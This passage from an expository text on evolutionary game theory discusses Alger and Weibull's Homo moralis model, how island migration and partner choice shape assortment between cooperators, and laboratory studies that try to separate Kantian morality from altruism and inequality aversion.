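If some offspring stay on their home island, several carriers of a new preference will soon live there and meet one another more often than by chance. This assortment disappears if all offspring migrate or if groups are extremely large. But neighbours also compete for the same places, as in Taylor's model of altruism in patches, so a neighbour's higher income can reduce one's fitness. In a war between islands, that higher income may raise one's fitness by helping the group to survive.

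Alger and colleagues found that selection still favours a mix of self-interest and Kantian morality if people care about fitness. If they instead care about material payoffs, and these have only small effects on fitness, altruism or spite towards neighbours generally appears as a third motive.

A simplified case with two people shows where the third motive comes from. Suppose fitness is one's own material payoff minus λ times the partner's. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against y. Putting this fitness into the formula for *Homo moralis* gives

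(1 − r)·π(x, y) + r(1 − λ)·π(x, x) − λ(1 − r)·π(y, x).

The first term is self-interest and the second is the Kantian motive. The third is spite if λ is positive, because a partner's gain is then a loss to oneself, and altruism if λ is negative. In the fishing game with r = 1/2, people fish 3.64 if λ is zero. If competition between neighbours raises λ to 1/4, they fish 3.78. If λ is 1/2, spite and the Kantian motive cancel, and they fish 4, as payoff maximisers do. If a common enemy makes λ equal to −1/4, they fish 3.53.

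In the full model, a greater risk of war likewise turns spite into altruism. At one intermediate level of risk, people are neither spiteful nor altruistic, and only self-interest and morality motivate them. Cultural inheritance can make people less kind to their neighbours, because those who want to pass on their values must compete locally for converts.

The island model answers the complaint that σ is left unexplained, but only for people who migrate at random and do not choose their partners. In 2017 the economist Jonathan Newton showed that the result for *Homo moralis* no longer holds if the degree of assortment can evolve.

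### Choosing partners

Everyone prefers a cooperator as a partner in the donation game. If people could recognise cooperators perfectly and choose freely, cooperators would pair only with one another, so σ would be 1. Bergstrom considered the more realistic case in which everyone has a visible label that is sometimes wrong. People with the "cooperator" label choose one another, which leaves the rest to pair among themselves.

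Suppose labels are right 80 per cent of the time. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 0.68 and a defector's with probability 0.32, so σ is 0.36. That is just enough for cooperators to do better than defectors when b = 3 and c = 1. σ falls to about 0.02 if only 1 per cent cooperate, because most people labelled cooperators are then defectors, and also if 99 per cent cooperate, because most people labelled defectors are then cooperators.

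Cooperators therefore increase only when they make up between one third and two thirds of the population. They settle at two thirds if they start above one third, and disappear if they start below it. No single value of σ can describe this process, since σ changes as cooperation spreads. Alger and Weibull deliberately excluded partner choice, so their theorem is best suited to encounters in which people have little control over whom they meet, or choose partners for reasons unrelated to preferences.

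### Kantian motives in the laboratory

An experimenter can try to separate morality from altruism by letting one player see what the other has done. Suppose two people play the donation game in turn, with b = 3 and c = 1. An altruist who moves second and has α above 1/3 will help whatever the first player did, since help is always worth 3 to the partner. *Homo moralis* evaluates a whole plan for both roles. If κ is 1/2 and most people help first and return help, its best plan is to help first, return help and refuse to help a defector. Refusing would not lower anyone's payoff if everyone followed the plan, because nobody would defect first, and it raises the refuser's own payoff by 1 whenever someone does.

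However, a person who dislikes unequal outcomes could behave in the same way. If the other player helps, helping back gives both players 2, while defecting gives 3 to the defector and −1 to the helper. If the other player defects, helping gives −1 to the helper and 3 to the defector, while defecting gives both 0. Researchers therefore need choices from games with different payoffs to tell these motives apart.

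Friedel Bolle and Peter Ockenfels reported in 1990 that individual moral standards explained behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma better than altruism did. In 2020 Topi Miettinen, Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and Weibull compared how well six utility functions explained choices in a prisoner's dilemma in which players move in turn. Alger cites their study as evidence that experiments can distinguish morality from altruism.

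The most direct estimates come from van Leeuwen and Alger, in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*. They observed people's choices in several social dilemmas and used a statistical method to sort participants into types. Two or three types described the participants well, and each combined a Kantian concern with a dislike of earning more than the partner, a dislike of earning less, or both.

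The 2021 draft by van Leeuwen and Alger had fitted two types, one combining morality with a dislike of inequality and the other combining it with spite. The Kantian concern appears in both analyses, so it is a more secure finding than the motives that accompany it. The island model also predicts a mixture of motives for choices about money.

A positive estimate of κ could mean that people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do, but they may instead have learned a rule, such as returning favours, that leads to the same choices. Gavassa Pérez (2022), in *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, suggests that people may also cooperate to avoid blame. Such rules could still have spread for the reasons in Alger and Weibull's theory, which allows for cultural inheritance, but the estimates cannot show that they did.

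Measuring κ alone cannot test the theory's more distinctive prediction, that κ equals σ. Experimenters usually match strangers at random, which makes σ close to zero, so people who adjusted their morality to the situation should behave selfishly. If subjects don't, a defender of the theory has to assume that they bring to the laboratory a morality suited to the people they normally deal with. Alger and Weibull propose comparing cultures to see whether differences in behaviour match differences in assortment. That would be a stronger test if researchers measured assortment independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.
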